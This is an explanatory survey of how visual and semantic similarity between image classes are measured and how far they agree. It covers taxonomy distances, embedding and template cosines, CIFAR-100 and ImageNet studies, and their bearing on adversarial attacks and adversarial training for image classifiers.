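# Visual and semantic similarity of image classes, and what their mismatch does to adversarial robustness

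## What does it mean for classes to look alike but differ in meaning?

Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as tulip, bus or wolf. Two classes are visually similar when their pictures look alike, and semantically similar when the things pictured are close in what they are or what they are for. Classes are often similar in both ways, since animals of one family tend to share a body plan and most vehicles have wheels, but neither kind of similarity guarantees the other. This mismatch matters for adversarial robustness, the study of how classifiers behave when someone slightly alters an image to make them fail. A classifier learns from pictures and labels that carry no information about what the classes mean, so it tends to confuse classes that look alike. These errors can be serious when the classes differ greatly in meaning.

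### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The last layer but one yields a list of features. These are numbers that rise and fall with patterns in the image, such as an outline or a texture, though few of them have a tidy description in words. For every class the network also holds a list of weights, as long as the list of features. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the sum is the score of that class:

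$$z_c = w_c^\top h$$

Here $h$ is the list of features and $w_c$ the weights of class $c$. The network then converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one and predicts the class with the highest probability. ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to show how tightly networks pack their classes.

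Geometrically, then, each class is a direction in the space of features, and two classes whose directions nearly coincide will both score highly on the same images. Stevinson and colleagues trained each of their networks five times from different random starting points and compared how the class directions lay relative to one another. The arrangements correlated at between 0.80 and 0.99 across runs. They conclude that the data fix the arrangement, in particular which classes share visual features, and they note that "cat" tends to lie near "dog". (Cats and dogs are alike in both senses, so this pair cannot tell us which kind of similarity does the work.)

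Ordinary training does not explicitly reward a network for treating related classes as close. It adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If a network gives "tulip" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of a tulip, the loss is $-\ln 0.6$, or about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "rose" or to "bus". Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that this set-up contains no information about how classes relate, and that the usual accuracy figures have the same defect because they count all wrong classes as equally wrong.

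### Four combinations

Crossing the two kinds of similarity gives four cases.

| | Look alike | Look unlike |
|---|---|---|
| **Close in meaning** | rose and tulip | orchid and sunflower |
| **Distant or opposed in meaning** | spoon and knife, for a system that sorts safe objects from dangerous ones | tulip and bus |

The rose, the tulip and the bus are classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday classes that is often used in this field. The orchid and the sunflower are an example from Brust and Denzler (2018), *Not just a matter of semantics*. Both are flowers, so any taxonomy puts them close together, but they look quite different. CIFAR-100 also groups them under "flowers", with roses, tulips and poppies, yet Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2023), in *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, call this a visual group and describe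 its members as highly similar in appearance. Both views are reasonable, because an orchid looks less like a sunflower than like another orchid, but more like a sunflower than like a bus or a wardrobe. Visual and semantic similarity are both matters of degree, and the table shows only the extreme cases.

The spoon and knife example also comes from Abreu and colleagues, who imagine a system that separates child-safe objects from hazardous ones. A spoon resembles a knife in size, material and outline, but confusing the two would defeat the system's purpose. Both are cutlery, though, so they are opposed only for this task. A soccer ball and a football helmet look alike and are also far apart in an ordinary taxonomy. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) gives them as neighbours in a network's outputs but distant in WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns by "is a kind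 of" relations.

Classes can also look alike because their pictures share a background. When Brust and Denzler searched CIFAR-100 for the class pairs whose visual and semantic similarity disagreed most, the three pairs they show all matched "forest" with an animal. People photograph these animals among trees, so the pictures look similar, but a forest and a deer are only distantly related in a hierarchy of nouns. Brust and Denzler suspect that the disagreement arises partly because each picture has only one label, even when it shows both a deer and a forest.

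### Why appearance and meaning come apart

People divide things into classes for many reasons, and appearance is only one of them. An image records shape, colour, texture and background. If the reason for separating two classes doesn't show in any of these, no one can infer it from the image.

Visual and semantic similarity often differ because semantic categories group objects by function. WordNet counts both umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", and Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, use this pair to explain why a hierarchy of word meanings makes a poor hierarchy of visible objects. They rebuilt the part of WordNet that covers ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by deleting nodes such as "covering" and regrouping classes by visual characteristics. Then they showed people pictures from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new pictures into one or the other. People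 sorted more accurately with the rebuilt groups than with WordNet's original groups. So function-based groups are hard for people as well as neural networks when they have only the pictures to go on.

Ancestry is a better guide to looks, but it fails for fine distinctions between species. *CrypticBio* (Manolache, Schouten and Vanschoren, 2025) collected about 52,000 groups of species that are nearly indistinguishable by eye, using records from a website where volunteers identify the species in each other's wildlife photographs and correct mistakes. In one example, two bird species look the same but live in different regions, so the photograph's location identifies the species when the image alone cannot.

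How dangerous a species is need not match its ancestry or its appearance. In SnakeCLEF2023, a competition to identify 1,784 snake species from photographs, the score gave a weight of 5 to the rate of mistaking venomous snakes for harmless ones, 2 to the rate of the reverse mistake, and 1 to the rate of confusing one harmless species with another. A taxonomy could not supply these weights, because taxonomic distance is the same in both directions, whereas calling a viper harmless is much worse than the reverse. *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning entry, which dealt with venomous species partly outside the classifier. A fixed rule changed the answer to a venomous species whenever the classifier's confidence was low and any of its five most probable species was venomous. The rule raised the score on the public leaderboard from 91.98% to 93.65%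 without making venomous species any more alike in the network's features.

Other relations are matters of fact or custom that photographs don't show. For example, a street scene doesn't show that Paris is the capital of France, as London is of the United Kingdom. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, tested language models on 15,455 analogies of this general kind, and tested vision models on the same analogies using photographs of the concepts. Every language model placed the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. They also compared single photographs with their captions. Two city scenes scored 0.96 for visual similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, but their captions scored only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds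 on branches had nearly identical captions (0.97) but no visual similarity (-0.06).

Gideoni and colleagues argue that such gaps come from the data and will therefore persist in larger models. That seems right for facts that a photograph doesn't show. The analogy test supports their claim for concepts, since it averaged about five to ten photographs of each, but the comparison with captions used single images. The gap between visual and textual similarity may be smaller when averaged over hundreds of pictures of a class than it is for a striking pair of images. They found that the two similarities differed by more than 0.4 in only about 2% of pairs.

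The literature uses the word "semantic" in two senses. It can refer to a general taxonomy such as WordNet, or to a grouping that someone has chosen for one application. Abreu and colleagues give an extreme example of the second sense. One of their "semantic" groups contains the butterfly, the couch, the lion, the rose and the motorcycle, chosen because they have nothing visible in common. WordNet treats rose and tulip as close relatives, but this grouping separates them and puts the rose with the couch. A claim that a classifier has become "more semantically aligned" therefore means little until one knows which taxonomy or grouping it refers to.

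### Small changes that alter the label

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer while a person would still name the picture correctly. Write $x$ for the original image and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker must keep the size of $\delta$ within a limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon), and there are two common ways to measure that size:

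$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The first, the l2 norm, is straight-line distance, with each colour value of each pixel as a coordinate. The second, the l-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value. A CIFAR-100 image has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value shift at once by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If they all shift by the full amount, the l2 length of the change is about 1.74. An l2 limit of 1 lets every value shift by between 4 and 5 steps, or one value shift across its full range. The same epsilon therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) says l-infinity is popular because it allows the widest range of perturbations for a given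 epsilon.

Neither norm measures how similar two images look to people. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the limit on perturbation size as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and calls for better ones. The stand-in fails at large values of epsilon. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) shows an image of a ship to which an l2 perturbation of size 1.5 to 2 has added a visible wheel. The network classified the result as an automobile, an understandable mistake given the wheel.

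To find a perturbation, the attacker looks for the one that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $y$ the true label and $L$ the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method. In each step the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in every pixel value, nudges all the values in the direction that raises it, and, if the total change now exceeds epsilon, pulls the image back to the nearest permitted point. For the l-infinity norm one step reads

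$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

with $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the pulling back. For l2 the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, in place of its signs. In their 2022 experiments Abreu and colleagues used ten steps of a quarter of epsilon each.

PGD seems to come close to finding the worst perturbation, though it does not always find it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although in related runs the end points lay far apart. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. However, two runs from one image could reach similar losses and still end in different wrong classes.

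The attack just described is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. Most published robustness figures come from untargeted attacks, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes targeted attacks as less common. Untargeted attacks also reveal more about the relation between looks and meaning. Their formula includes only the true class, so where the image ends up depends on how the classifier has arranged its classes.

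The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images that an attack has just perturbed against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as one minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the perturbed images. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks tested (CIFAR-10 is a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100). The formula shares a limitation of ordinary training, since it favors the true class but does not account for which wrong class the network predicts when it fails.

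Some misclassifications are worse than others. A self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist will probably still slow down and leave room, but one that mistakes the pedestrian for a fallen branch may not. Abreu and colleagues use this example to introduce mistake severity, which is how far in meaning the predicted class is from the true one, measured only over misclassified images. Distance in meaning is a convenient substitute for judging how bad every possible confusion would be, which would take 9,900 separate judgements for 100 classes. The substitute is sometimes wrong, since a taxonomy would class mistaking a knife for a spoon as mild even though it could be dangerous.

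Severity is measured only on the images that a classifier gets wrong, so it can stay the same while accuracy rises. Bertinetto and colleagues found this when they compared well-known ImageNet networks from several years. The later networks made far fewer mistakes than the earlier ones, but their mistakes were about as severe.

An attack deliberately causes additional mistakes, so it becomes more important to know which wrong class the model will predict. Will it assign a perturbed image to a class that looks like the true one or to a class that is close in meaning? Can training change this when the images don't show the relation people care about?

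## How is class similarity measured, and do the visual and semantic measures agree?

Testing whether an attack pushes images towards classes that look similar or classes that are close in meaning requires two scores for every pair of classes, one visual and one semantic. There are many ways to compute each score. The semantic measures mostly agree with one another, largely because they use the same taxonomy. The visual measures barely agree, which makes it hard to establish how visual similarity relates to semantic similarity.

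### Distance in a taxonomy

WordNet links nouns by "is a kind of", so any two classes meet somewhere further up the hierarchy. Take a toy taxonomy with six classes, listed after the colons:

```
thing
├── living thing
│   ├── flower: rose, tulip
│   └── animal: deer, wolf
├── place
│   └── landscape: forest
└── artefact
    └── vehicle: bus
```

Every class has depth 4, counting "thing" as depth 1. The lowest common ancestor of two classes, written $a$ below, is the most specific node above both. It is "flower" for rose and tulip, "living thing" for rose and deer, and "thing" for deer and forest.

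Path similarity counts the links $d(x,y)$ on the shortest route between two classes and converts the count into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{path}(x,y)=\frac{1}{1+d(x,y)}$$

Wu-Palmer similarity compares the depth of the common ancestor with the depths of the two classes:

$$\text{WUP}(x,y)=\frac{2\,\text{depth}(a)}{\text{depth}(x)+\text{depth}(y)}$$

LCA height is the number of links from two classes' lowest common ancestor down to the furthest class beneath it. It is a distance, so it rises as the classes become less related. Researchers often use it to score how bad a classifier's mistake is.

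Another approach treats each class as the set $A(x)$ of its ancestors and itself, and measures how much two such sets overlap:

$$\text{overlap}(x,y)=\frac{|A(x)\cap A(y)|}{|A(x)\cup A(y)|}$$

The Jiang-Conrath distance replaces links with information. To learn that something is a "thing" is to learn nothing, whereas "flower" rules out a great deal. If $p(x)$ is the share of all images that fall under node $x$, the information content of the node is $I(x)=-\log p(x)$, and the distance is

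$$d_{JC}(x,y)=I(x)+I(y)-2\,I(a)$$

*Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet* (Deselaers and Ferrari, 2011) estimates $p(x)$ from the number of images in each category. Brust and Denzler instead compute information content from the taxonomy alone, using a node's depth and the number of nodes below it.

The path between rose and deer, for example, has four links, so their path similarity is 1/5. Their lowest common ancestor, "living thing", has depth 2 and is two links above each class, so their Wu-Palmer similarity is 4/8. They share two ancestors out of six nodes. If every class has the same number of pictures, two thirds of the pictures fall under "living thing" and one sixth under each of the two classes, so the Jiang-Conrath distance is $2\ln\frac{2}{3}-2\ln\frac{1}{6}$, or 2.77.

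| Measure | Rose and tulip | Rose and deer | Deer and forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path similarity | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Wu-Palmer similarity | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ancestor overlap | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LCA height (a distance) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Jiang-Conrath distance | 1.39 | 2.77 | 3.58 |

All five put the three pairs in the same order and differ only in the spacing.

The toy taxonomy also shows the main weakness of these measures, which is that they produce ties. Nine of its fifteen pairs meet only at "thing", and each measure gives all nine the same value, so deer and forest are rated as unrelated as rose and bus. WordNet has more levels, but Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, point out that its similarity values also repeat often among distant classes. When several classes tie as the least similar to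 a given class, the one selected is whichever the sorting routine happens to put last.

Uneven detail causes another problem. Inserting "mammal" between "animal" and its two classes raises the Wu-Palmer similarity of deer and wolf from 0.75 to 0.80 and lowers the path similarity of deer and bus from 0.14 to 0.125, although the classes themselves haven't changed. (The Jiang-Conrath distance stays the same, because "mammal" covers exactly the same pictures as "animal".) The effect is much larger in WordNet. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the full paths of three ImageNet classes: golden retriever (depth 18), garbage truck (12) and coral reef (8). The truck has a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.27 to the retriever and 0.30 to the reef. It shares a more specific ancestor with the retriever, but the retriever's greater depth, which comes from WordNet's detailed classification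 of dogs, lowers the score.

Someone also has to match each class label to the right WordNet entry. CIFAR-100 labels are plain words, and when Filus and colleagues looked up "plate," the default entry was the home plate of a baseball field. They corrected such cases by hand after looking at the images, which is manageable for 100 classes but slow and error-prone for thousands.

### Class names in language models

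A language model can do without the taxonomy. It converts a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model has learned to place near the embeddings of related texts. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of the name of class $x$, such as "school bus", the similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{e(x)^\top e(y)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(y)\|}$$

Filus and Cruz-Duarte computed this with two text models, BERT and TinyLLAMA, and with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. They wanted a better way to choose the target label of an attack, but one of their tests uses no attacks or images. For each ImageNet class, they took the class that a semantic measure rates as most similar and checked where it ranked in an image classifier's own list of similar classes. WordNet's and CLIP's choices were closest to the classifier's, and TinyLLAMA's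 were furthest away. For the least similar class, CLIP matched the classifier best. This fits what we know about ties in WordNet, which separates close relatives well but distant ones hardly at all.

Embeddings give a continuous score and need no manual mapping, but a class name can be ambiguous. The embedding of "plate" may reflect its baseball sense, for example, and without a manual mapping no one checks for this error. Words that often occur together may also have similar embeddings even if they name dissimilar things. CLIP's good result needs careful interpretation because its embeddings of names come from training on images, which makes it partly a visual measure.

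### How alike two classes look

The crudest visual measure compares two images pixel by pixel. With $n$ colour values per image, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

and the mean absolute difference replaces the square with $|x_i-y_i|$. Both react strongly to things that hardly matter to a viewer. Shift a picture sideways by one pixel, and its distance to other pictures, even to its unshifted self, can change a good deal.

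The structural similarity index, or SSIM, tries to follow human vision more closely. It compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of contrast) and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

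The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Engineers designed SSIM to measure how much compression degrades a picture, which is a different task from comparing photographs of different objects, such as a rose and a bus.

GIST summarises the layout of a whole scene. It divides the image into a four-by-four grid and uses filters to measure how strongly each cell contains edges of various directions and sizes. In Deselaers and Ferrari's version, three colour planes, 16 cells and 20 filters give each image a list of 960 numbers, and the distance between two images is the distance between their lists. GIST ignores exact pixel positions, but it describes the scene rather than the object, so a deer in a wood and an empty wood will have similar lists.

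These measures all compare individual images, so comparing classes takes a further step. Brust and Denzler averaged over every pair containing one image from each class. Deselaers and Ferrari compared the mean GIST descriptor of one class with each image of the other.

A trained classifier offers a shortcut, because it already holds a list of weights for each class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, treat this list as a template of what the class looks like and use the cosine of two templates as visual similarity:

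$$\text{Vis}(i,j)=\frac{w_i^\top w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}$$

The cosine between two classes' templates can measure their similarity because classes with similar templates score highly on the same images. It takes little compute and needs no images, but each network has its own templates. Mopuri and colleagues compared four ImageNet networks and found that the cosine for a given pair of classes varied little between them, with an average variance of 0.0006. This is small relative to the full range from -1 to 1, though most pairs may fall in a much narrower range. Filus and Cruz-Duarte think the networks differ too much for the templates to serve as a common measure. To reduce the effect of such differences, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, rescale each network's cosines and average them across ten networks.

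Alternatively one can count mistakes. Arino and Kikuta (2018), in *ClassSim*, start from the idea that two classes are similar to the extent that a picture of one could just as well have been a picture of the other. Nobody can compute that overlap exactly, so they estimate it from a classifier's errors:

$$\text{ClassSim}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{j|i}}{N_i}+\frac{N_{i|j}}{N_j}\right)$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of pictures of class $i$, and $N_{j|i}$ is the number of those the classifier assigns to class $j$. If a network calls 12 of 100 roses tulips and 8 of 100 tulips roses, their ClassSim is 0.10. The estimate assumes that the classifier has captured the true distribution of the images, so a badly trained network will make classes look more alike than they are. A good network causes the opposite problem, because it never confuses the classes in most pairs, and those pairs all tie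 at zero.

Arino and Kikuta avoided some of these zeros by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so that one picture could count towards several classes. They tested their measure, ClassSim, on 11,803 pictures in 16 classes from an image search engine. ClassSim rated "buildings" as the class most similar to "city", while an older method that compares colours and other simple features of image patches chose "ocean". ClassSim also paired "sunset" with "sunrise", while the older method matched one of the two with the F-16, a fighter jet.

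Arino and Kikuta count these results in favour of ClassSim, and most people would agree that cities are more like buildings than like oceans. But they might agree because of how the pictures look or because of what the words mean. The same doubt applies to similarity measured from a classifier's templates or mistakes. Training on labels teaches a network which visual differences to ignore, even though the labels don't indicate that a rose is related to a tulip. A network that must put red and white roses in one class learns to ignore their colour, although colour is part of how a flower looks. Brust and Denzler warn that learned features may not reflect visible changes, because training optimises them for semantic distinctions. The line between the two kinds of similarity is blurred in researchers' terms as well: Mopuri and colleagues call the cosine between templates "visual similarity",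 while Bersch and colleagues use nearly the same formula for "semantic distance".

If templates or confusions agree with WordNet better than pixels do, part of that agreement comes from human categories introduced by the labels. Circularity is also a concern when someone uses templates to explain attacks. The network computes its class scores from the templates, so we should expect its errors to be related to them.

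### The test on CIFAR-100

Brust and Denzler compared the two kinds of similarity most directly. They matched the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 to WordNet and computed five semantic measures for every pair: graph distance, a variant by Resnik that accounts for the depth of the whole taxonomy, ancestor overlap, a dissimilarity based on the ratio of distinct to shared ancestors, and Jiang-Conrath distance. Their five visual measures were mean squared error, mean absolute difference, SSIM, GIST distance and the confusions of five ResNet-32 networks. They averaged each visual measure except the confusions over all 10,000 pairs of test images from the two classes. They converted distances $d$ into similarities by $1/(1+d)$, rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the five semantic measures into one score and the five visual measures into another.

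They then compared the scores by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how each measure ranks the pairs. The correlation is 1 when two measures rank all pairs identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Their baseline was a measure that is 1 for a class paired with itself and 0 for any other pair, which reflects only that different classes look different.

| Compared rankings | Rank correlation |
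|---|---|
| Semantic score and visual score | 0.23 |
| Baseline and visual score | 0.17 |
| Semantic score and network confusions | 0.39 |
| Baseline and network confusions | 0.21 |
| Visual score without confusions, and network confusions | 0.21 |
| The five semantic measures among themselves (mean) | 0.89 |
| The five visual measures among themselves (mean) | 0.17 |

When Brust and Denzler shuffled the class names in the taxonomy, its correlation with the visual score vanished. The taxonomy is therefore related to both the visual score and a network's confusions, and it predicts the confusions better. They attribute this to the network's capacity for abstraction, which resembles the way people build taxonomies. The circularity through labels is another way to describe the same thing. WordNet contains no pictures, yet it predicts confusions better (0.39) than the pixel and layout measures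 do (0.21). This is probably because pixel error and GIST are poor measures of the aspects of appearance that a network uses, so the result doesn't show that the network responds to meaning rather than appearance.

The 0.89 agreement among semantic measures overstates how well independent measures of meaning would agree. Brust and Denzler acknowledge that all five measures use the same hierarchy, and some also rank class pairs identically. In a tree, Resnik's variant is a constant minus the graph distance, so the two give the same ranking. The ratio of distinct to shared ancestors also gives the same ranking as ancestor overlap, which leaves about three distinct measures. The 0.17 agreement among visual measures means that switching from one to another can almost completely change which classes count as look-alikes.

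How much should one make of 0.23 against 0.17? Less than the comparison suggests, because the baseline could hardly have scored higher. It marks only 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, and a yes-or-no measure of that kind cannot correlate strongly with a full ranking. Even if the 100 identical pairs are the 100 most similar ones, the rank correlation is only

$$\sqrt{3\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 0.17$$

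The baseline therefore scored as high as it could, and the gap of 0.06 doesn't measure what the taxonomy adds. A fairer test is how well semantic similarity predicts visual similarity among pairs of different classes. Assuming the identical pairs rank at the top of both measures, removing them lowers the correlation only from 0.23 to about 0.21.

(The baseline's correlation with confusions, 0.21, is above this ceiling. Ties raise the ceiling, and 0.21 is roughly what one would expect if all five networks together never confused about two thirds of the pairs.)

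Noise works in the other direction. If the visual score is a poor measurement, its correlation with anything will be lower than the correlation that a perfect measurement would show. Statisticians correct for this by estimating how reliable each score is. Suppose that the five visual measures are imperfect readings of one underlying visual similarity, with independent errors. Their mean agreement of 0.17 then implies a reliability for their average of

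$$\frac{5\times 0.17}{1+4\times 0.17}\approx 0.51$$

and the same formula gives 0.98 for the semantic score. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product gives

$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.51\times 0.98}}\approx 0.33$$

Starting from 0.21 instead gives about 0.3. These corrections are my rough arithmetic on Brust and Denzler's published figures, not their results, and the assumptions are shaky. Squared and absolute pixel differences share their errors, which would make the reliability too high and the correction too small. More seriously, pixel error and network confusion may not measure the same thing, in which case there is no true visual similarity to recover. The correction also treats rank correlations as ordinary ones. Still, it shows that noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relation.

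If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that, of two randomly chosen pairs of classes, the pair whose classes are closer in meaning also looks more alike about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.33, it would be about 61%.

The two scores disagreed most on pairs of "forest" with an animal, and these pairs show one reason why the measured agreement is low. All five semantic measures follow only the "is a kind of" links in WordNet, so they don't count the fact that deer live in forests. Specialists call that kind of relation semantic relatedness and reserve the term similarity for the hierarchy. Since a single noun leaves out so much of a picture, Brust and Denzler suggest describing the whole picture. A sentence about a deer standing among trees and tall grass is closer to a sentence about a forest of trees and bushes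 than "deer" is to "forest". On this view, richer descriptions would increase the measured agreement.

### Close relatives and distant ones

Deselaers and Ferrari reached a more optimistic conclusion in an earlier study of over nine million ImageNet pictures in nearly 15,000 categories. They plotted visual distance against Jiang-Conrath semantic distance and found that visual distance rose steadily as semantic distance increased. They concluded that visual similarity "truly conveys semantic similarity".

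This is compatible with a correlation of 0.23, because their curves show averages over many pairs at each semantic distance. Averaging removes the scatter that lowers the correlation, so a smooth average trend can still predict individual pairs badly.

Their most useful result is that backgrounds affect how visual distance relates to semantic distance. For about 142,000 pictures they also had boxes drawn around the object, so they could repeat the measurement on the object alone. Among closely related categories, such as dogs and horses, visual distance rose with semantic distance much faster for the cropped objects than for the full pictures. The animals look different, but people photograph them in similar places, and the shared background hides the difference. Among very distant categories the pattern reversed. Visual distance levelled off for the cropped objects, which beyond a certain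 point all look about equally different from one another. It kept rising for the full pictures because animals and man-made objects appear in different surroundings.

If that holds in general, it helps to explain the weak correlation on CIFAR-100. Most pairs of classes in a varied collection are dissimilar. For these pairs, the taxonomy produces ties and arbitrary differences in depth, and the objects have no clear order of similarity either. A rank correlation over all pairs gives them the same weight as the much rarer similar pairs, for which both kinds of measure are more informative.

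Deselaers and Ferrari also measured how varied each category looks. Narrow categories, deep in the hierarchy, were more uniform than broad ones. A single typical picture was least representative for man-made things defined by function, such as grates. Pictures of rift valleys, mostly sky and grass, were among the most uniform.

They then tried using the relation to decide whether two pictures show the same kind of object. For each picture they found the 400 most similar ImageNet pictures, then compared the categories of the two sets. This scored 74.7%, against 67.4% for comparing the two pictures directly by GIST and 50% for guessing. Adding up the taxonomy's Jiang-Conrath distances between the neighbours' categories scored only 63.8%, lower than the GIST comparison, which uses no semantic information.

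Filus and colleagues look only at each class's strongest links, and do so with modern networks. They trained eight classifiers on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and computed the cosine between every two templates. They then kept only a maximum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all classes without loops and has the highest total similarity. For each remaining link they looked up the depth of the common ancestor in WordNet. The mean of these depths is their measure of how specific the network's sense of similarity is:

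$$SD=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\text{depth}\big(a(x,y)\big)$$

where $E$ is the set of links. A tree built from WordNet's own similarities gives the value to aim at, about 8.5. The eight networks scored between 7.1 and 7.6. Two models that had not learned from class labels did slightly better, with 7.7 for DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, and 7.8 for CLIP. (Filus and colleagues compared mean features for these two, since neither has class templates.)

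So the classes that a network represents as most alike are usually related in meaning too. Filus and colleagues also claim that networks encode "highly specific semantic hierarchies", but their numbers support this less well. At depth 7 in WordNet, a golden retriever is only an "animal" and a garbage truck only a "container", so an average of 7.5 must mix some very close pairs with some very loose ones. They also give no value for randomly linked classes, so it is unclear how far above chance the networks are. DINOv2's result does help with the circularity. It never saw a label, yet its strongest links were on average about as specific as those of the other networks, so labels can't be the only reason why classes that a network represents as alike tend to be related in meaning.

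Some links join classes that are only loosely related in WordNet. One network linked "coral reef" to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on reefs, and to the bolete, a mushroom. Reefs and fish appear in the same pictures, while boletes grow in clusters that look like coral. For both pairs, the closest category they share in WordNet is "object". Another network linked the toucan to the green mamba, a snake, apparently because both have green markings and similar surroundings. These two are more closely related, since both are vertebrates. A single visual score can't show whether a link comes from the object or its background.

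Filus and colleagues also checked whether a network's templates predict its mistakes. They built a second tree from each network's confusions and counted the links it shared with the first. Networks with higher depth scores had more shared links. This is suggestive at best, because they tested only eight networks and the scores fell in a narrow range, but it fits Brust and Denzler's finding that confusions match the taxonomy more closely than pixel similarity does.

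### Modern features and human judgement

Visual and semantic similarity are not interchangeable, even with better features. The clearest recent evidence comes from Bersch and colleagues, who cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them into backgrounds from which another object had been removed. They ordered the combinations by the averaged distance between the classifier templates for the pasted and removed objects' classes. In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew, with a total drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points. When they reordered the same classes by WordNet distance or by CLIP's embeddings of the class names, the accuracy curves had different shapes, so these semantic rankings were not equivalent to the template ranking.

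To reduce the circularity, they repeated the test with templates learned on top of features from three self-supervised models, which had not learned from human category labels. The steady decline remained. This check removes only part of the circularity, because the templates still need labels.

The same experiments measure how much of a class's appearance is background. Six representative models identified the missing object's class, out of 1,000, from the background alone 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, roughly nine times as many as expected by chance. Backgrounds therefore link classes systematically, well beyond occasional pairs such as forest and deer.

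Two further measurements compare language and vision models directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took 161 class names and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each in 23 language models with its ten nearest in 14 self-supervised vision models. The alignment was 0.215, where 1 would mean identical neighbours. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) scored class similarities on Mini-ImageNet by their alignment with WordNet and found 0.85 for DINOv2 and 0.82 for CLIP, much like ordinary classifiers. Learning from captions did not bring CLIP any closer to the taxonomy, and its similarities included more links between loosely related classes. (The two scores come from different methods, and neither is comparable with Brust and Denzler's correlations.)

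Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, compared several visual representations with two sets of human similarity judgements. Seven of eight trained networks correlated with these judgements at between 0.39 and 0.70, whereas a network with random weights reached 0.11. Trained features thus match human judgements much better than untrained ones do, and presumably much better than the pixel measures that dominated the earlier comparison.

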